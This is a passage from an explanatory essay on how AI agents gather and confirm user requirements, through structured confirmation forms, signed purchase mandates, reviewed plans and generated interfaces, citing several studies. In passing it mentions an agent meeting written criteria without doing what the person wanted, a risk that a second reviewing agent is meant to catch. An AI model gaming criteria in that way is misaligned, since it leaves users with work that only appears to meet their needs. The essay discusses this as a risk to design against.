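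The feature also suits confirmations. In Model Context Protocol's (2026) announcement of the July version, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, says its tools will be able to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. Four days earlier, Agent Client Protocol's *elicitation stabilized* (2026) announced a similar feature for another standard. Structured questions are therefore becoming a normal part of agent software, though the standards don't show how often agents use them well.

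### Signed purchases and reviewed plans

A signed purchase mandate protects the values after the customer has approved them. This digital document states what the agent may buy, and its cryptographic signature no longer matches if anyone changes the document. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has one kind of mandate for a specific basket of goods and another for purchases the agent makes while the customer is away.

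Suppose a user signs a mandate for a prepaid dinner for two on 11 December at £90. If her agent then tries to pay for seven people, the seller can see that the order doesn't match what she signed. The mandate also gives both sides a record if they disagree later.

But a signature proves only what she approved. Mizuho's mistaken order for 610,000 shares at 1 yen could have had a valid signature. A mandate for use in her absence is even looser. "Dinner on Friday for up to £100" allows a table for two even if five people are coming. She can add more limits, but the agent will have to ask her again more often when the restaurant can't meet them.

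For larger jobs, such as writing a program, a list of fields isn't enough. The agent can write a plan for the person to review before the work starts. An essay published by O'Reilly recommends asking for the smallest specification that would let another agent do the work safely, with assumptions, open questions and the tests the result must pass. A different agent then looks for contradictions, vague terms and ways to meet the written criteria without doing what the person wanted, and a person reviews what is left.

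Tests also check the result, which the booking form never did. They correspond to Hoare's R, which describes what must be true when the program finishes. If the plan in the Texas rate-limiter exercise had said "reject a cost of zero", a test could have caught all six programs.

The essay warns that a precise plan can still describe what the person wrote rather than what she meant, and that an agent may then build the wrong thing well. Old plans can also mislead agents once the code has changed. The essay is one developer's opinion and includes no measurements, but the advice is sensible. Claude Code users reject many plans, which suggests that people do read them. Reading a plan takes longer than answering a question, though, so nobody should have to review one for a small request such as arranging a dinner.

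### Forms that change with the request

These designs can bring back the faults of fixed forms. A slot-filling program may have no slot for the wheelchair, an MCP form may start with the wrong default, and a customer who has to sign every small purchase may stop reading what she signs.

The best reply is that an agent can choose the fields for each request. It could skip the date, which the customer has already given, and show two buttons for the meaning of "seven". If she mentions her father's wheelchair, it could add a question about steps at the entrance, which other customers wouldn't see. Like the controls in the map-making study, the form would let her recognize a choice instead of having to think of it.

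Some evidence suggests that people like such forms and benefit from them. SALT-NLP (2025), a research group, reports that people preferred model-generated interfaces to ordinary chat in over 70% of cases. *Software as Content* (2026) summarizes a study of GenerativeGUI, a system that generates new controls in a chat at each turn. The controls reduced mental effort and saved people time, but they could make the system less effective when they offered too few options for clarifying a request. This problem seems very similar to that of the prescription menus that lacked the right directions.

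In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues had 12 people design two interfaces with an AI model, one by writing their own prompts and the other by answering generated questions. Their tool takes a description of one to three sentences, then generates questions in five categories, including how people will use the interface and what it should avoid. Each question has ready-made options and a text box. When they answered questions, participants needed significantly fewer revisions and reported thinking more carefully about their requirements. They also spent longer on the first prompt, and some felt constrained even with the text boxes.

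Speed is another problem. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), which describes the system behind SALT-NLP's results, reports delays of up to several minutes. The system also generated an interface for every request, needed or not. A restaurant form with three boxes should take much less time, and newer models are faster, but a plain question would be better if the form took longer to appear than to fill in.

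People may also check the result less carefully after answering questions. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who had been asked clarifying questions reviewed the model's response for 55.0 seconds on average, compared with 80.7 seconds for those who hadn't. Review times were about the same whether or not the response broke one of their requirements. Shorter review may be reasonable if the questions have already settled the important points, but it is risky if the agent asked about the party size and then got the date wrong. The final booking should therefore still mark any value the customer didn't give.

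The three comparisons tested generated forms or questions against chat or free-form prompts. None included a well-designed fixed form. They support using structure in a conversation, but they don't show that choosing fields for each request avoids the old faults. A model generating a form may also leave out a box that the task needs. The restaurant's fixed form always has a box for the time, and a designer can test it once, whereas a generated form may differ each time.

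A designer can combine the two. Ordinary software keeps the list of required fields and won't book until each has a value from an acceptable source. The model decides how to ask for missing values and which extra questions the request calls for. If the model forgets to ask for the time, the software blocks the booking. The customer can still mention the steps in a text box if the model doesn't ask about them.
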